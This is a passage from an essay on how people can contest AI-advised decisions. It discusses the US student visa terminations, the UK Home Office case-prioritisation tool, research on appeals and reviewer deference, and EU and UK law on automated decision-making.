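State Department officials took about fifteen minutes to decide that DHS should terminate all the records on its lists, according to Judge Jeffrey White's account, quoted in Reason. Watson described weekly batches over at least three weeks, so the two accounts may concern different stages. Under either account, students had little opportunity to respond.

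DHS reactivated the student records on 25 April 2025, but the State Department declined to restore the visas, according to AIP. One student's restored record will always show the earlier termination because the system can't delete its history, Law & Crime reports. She expects to need a new consular interview. An official or a program could later wrongly count that entry against her.

The students got their records back without changing the method that had taken them away. The day after DHS reactivated the records, it issued a message that appeared to give the same kind of action a firmer legal basis. The August 2026 ruling went further, declaring that the government can't use its revocation and deportation powers against protected speech. That limits what any list or AI tool can lawfully lead to, but the ruling doesn't show people whether a tool flagged them or why.

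### The Home Office tool

The Home Office, which runs Britain's immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which cases caseworkers should handle and what they should do next. In November 2024, The Guardian reported on partly redacted documents about the tool, which the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. Caseworkers could reject a recommendation, but they had a reason not to, because they had to explain a rejection in writing and did not have to explain an acceptance.

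The Home Office replied that the tool follows fixed rules, doesn't learn from data, and leaves a person responsible for every decision. None of this contradicts the report, because a caseworker can look at every recommendation and still find it easier to accept a doubtful one, especially with a long queue of cases. The documents show what the procedure required, but they don't establish how often anyone accepted bad advice because of it.

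Requiring caseworkers to give reasons only when they reject the tool's recommendation also harms people who want to appeal. When a caseworker accepts a recommendation, the file may contain only the tool's output, so the migrant has no human reasoning to dispute. According to Privacy International, the Home Office didn't tell people that the tool had processed their cases, so many wouldn't have known to ask about it. Requiring a short reason for both choices would remove the imbalance. If that took too long, supervisors could ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances.

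### Designing systems that people can challenge

*Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a chapter in Kevin Werbach's collection *After the Digital Tornado*, argues that transparency and explanations aren't enough. Disclosure can cover a system's existence, its rules or its individual results, and someone may learn one of these without the others. If a program weighs 500 features, a complete explanation would be useless, and a short one depends on someone choosing what to include. The program may also treat the same person differently next month.

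The chapter recommends that designers build a way to disagree into the system instead of leaving disagreement to a separate appeals process. It takes three principles from the designers of a tool that assesses psychotherapists. Developers should introduce such a system in stages with expert users who can criticise it. Users should be able to trace each prediction back to what produced it. They should also be able to record disagreements, so that patterns of harm become visible.

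These principles mostly help professionals. The therapist can challenge her assessment, and the chapter's main example is a lawyer using software to sort documents. A patient or an opposing party gets much less help. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) gives affected people a more direct role. Its framework includes a way to request human review and tools that let affected people or outside groups examine the system. A loan applicant might see the facts the lender used, mark one as wrong and get a new decision from a named person. The lender would then check whether the same error had affected other applicants.

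Pamuk doubts that better individual explanations would give people much power. She criticises counterfactual explanations, which tell someone what would have produced a different result. A lender might say, "We would have approved you if your income had been £200 a month higher." This is easy to act on, but it doesn't let the applicant judge whether income should count so heavily. Such explanations can also give institutions more control over people's lives. If a child protection program told parents they could keep their child by moving house, few would feel free to refuse.

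The visa case illustrates Pamuk's worry. "You would have kept your visa if you hadn't written that article" is a clear counterfactual that amounts to an instruction to keep quiet. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system to the public, in ordinary language and by standards that citizens have set politically. They would then have to defend revoking visas for opinions at all. But that justification wouldn't help a student whom the database had confused with someone of the same name. The student needs to know about the match, so individual reasons are still necessary, even if they are inadequate on their own.

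### Does a right of appeal make decisions fairer?

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge an automated loan process. They varied whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the result. A way to contest the result made the process seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight alone changed perceptions.

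In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between different ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a quick human review in which they could take part, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest. The two results are consistent with people caring more about having a human listen to them than about having a human somewhere in the process. The Home Office caseworkers would be part of the process but would not listen to the person affected.

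Both experiments measured what people thought of a process described to them, so they can't show whether appeals corrected more mistakes. An institution could win people's approval by offering a pleasant appeal that almost never succeeds. Participants in the second study also associated fairness with a better chance of a favourable outcome, so some may have valued review only because they hoped to win.

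Evidence on actual fairness comes mainly from people who use algorithmic advice, and it is discouraging. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had people predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or face another arrest if released before trial. People who saw a risk score made worse predictions than the score itself and were poor at judging its accuracy. The score also tended to raise their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. But these people were online participants, not judges, and they weren't hearing appeals. In an appeal, a defendant who can point out an error, such as an arrest that was really his brother's, may help a reviewer correct a decision they would otherwise get wrong.

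A better experiment would start with decisions whose correct answers the researchers know, introduce errors into some of them, and randomly assign people to different kinds of appeal. It could then measure:

Correction rate = wrong decisions that the appeal reversed ÷ all wrong decisions

Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people. If 20 of them appeal and 15 win, 75 percent of the appeals succeed, but only 15 percent of the wrongful refusals are corrected. The lender should also count the correct decisions that appeals overturned. I haven't found an experiment that reports both figures for appeals against AI-advised decisions.

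### When does advice count as a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company can still make them in some cases, such as when a contract requires it or the person affected explicitly consents. That person can then ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result.

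The word "solely" seems to exclude advice, since a lender can say that its officer made the decision. The EU's highest court limited this defence in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could have been left without legal protection, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, denied making the decision.

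The court didn't say how much reliance is enough. In the case before it, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The ruling would be harder to apply to the screeners in Lane and colleagues' experiment, who usually agreed with the AI but would often have reached the same decision without it. An applicant sees only her own result, so she can't tell how much the advice mattered. To find out, she would need the institution's records, or a regulator willing to examine them.

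Article 22 also protects people only when a decision about them uses their personal data. The farmers in Anthropic's fictional cooperative would probably have no claim under it. The analysts' recommendation would affect them, but it was about a programme, not any individual farmer.

In February 2025, the same court decided what explanation a person can demand. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but showing how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be.

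This last option is the counterfactual explanation that Pamuk criticises. It may be all that most people want for a phone contract, but it is less adequate when the important question is whether an institution should use a factor at all.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a human makes the final decision. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits and migration. A person can ask the organisation what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article gives her no new right to have the decision changed, and she gets an explanation only if she knows to ask for one.

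People may not be able to rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027. It appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because it lies outside the chapter on high-risk systems that the AI Omnibus postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk don't apply until the December date. An organisation that receives a request before then could argue that its system doesn't yet count as high-risk.

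The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions entirely by machine on a wider range of legal grounds, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

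These safeguards apply only if a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts. To use the safeguards, a migrant might therefore have to prove that a caseworker's approval was a formality. The rule about explaining rejections would help her argument but wouldn't prove it.

### Cost, gaming, secrecy and deference

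Effective appeals cost money. Spending an hour on each of the 6,400 names DHS sent to the State Department would have taken 16 people about ten weeks, while the original search took 10 to 20 employees two or three weeks. But a student can lose a degree and a home, and the government ended up paying lawyers to defend the results in courts across the country. It would be cheaper to write to people first and carefully review only the cases of those who reply. For a refused phone contract, quickly correcting the data and rerunning the system might be enough.

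Institutions also worry that people who know the rules will game them. This is a good reason to withhold some details of a fraud detector, but not to hide facts about a person from that person. Telling Patel about his own speeding ticket, for example, wouldn't have helped anyone evade the law. Some changes in behavior are welcome, as when an applicant pays off a debt to improve her credit score.

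People also change their behavior when the criteria are secret. An anonymous plaintiff in the Stanford case deleted a social media account and stopped attending protests, although officials had never told her what would count against her. The parties agreed that her only remaining public show of support for Palestinians was a pair of watermelon earrings that she could easily take off. People who don't know what will count against them may give up far more than a published rule would have required.

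Companies can also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that wants to protect its method must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer needs. National law can't give trade secrets priority in every case. The company no longer decides alone what the customer may see, though she has to trust the court's or regulator's judgement.

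Deference by reviewers is the hardest of these problems to solve. The human reviewers in the visa case, for example, approved almost every name. Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people often can't do the job the policies assign them. Oversight can then make a flawed system look legitimate and shift blame onto the person who signs off on the decision.

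An institution can make reviewers less likely to defer to the AI. A second reviewer could read the person's evidence and record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, so that any later change would be on record. The institution could also add cases with known errors to the reviewer's queue and count how many she catches. If she catches few, sending her more appeals won't help, and the institution should stop using the AI for those decisions until it finds a review that works.
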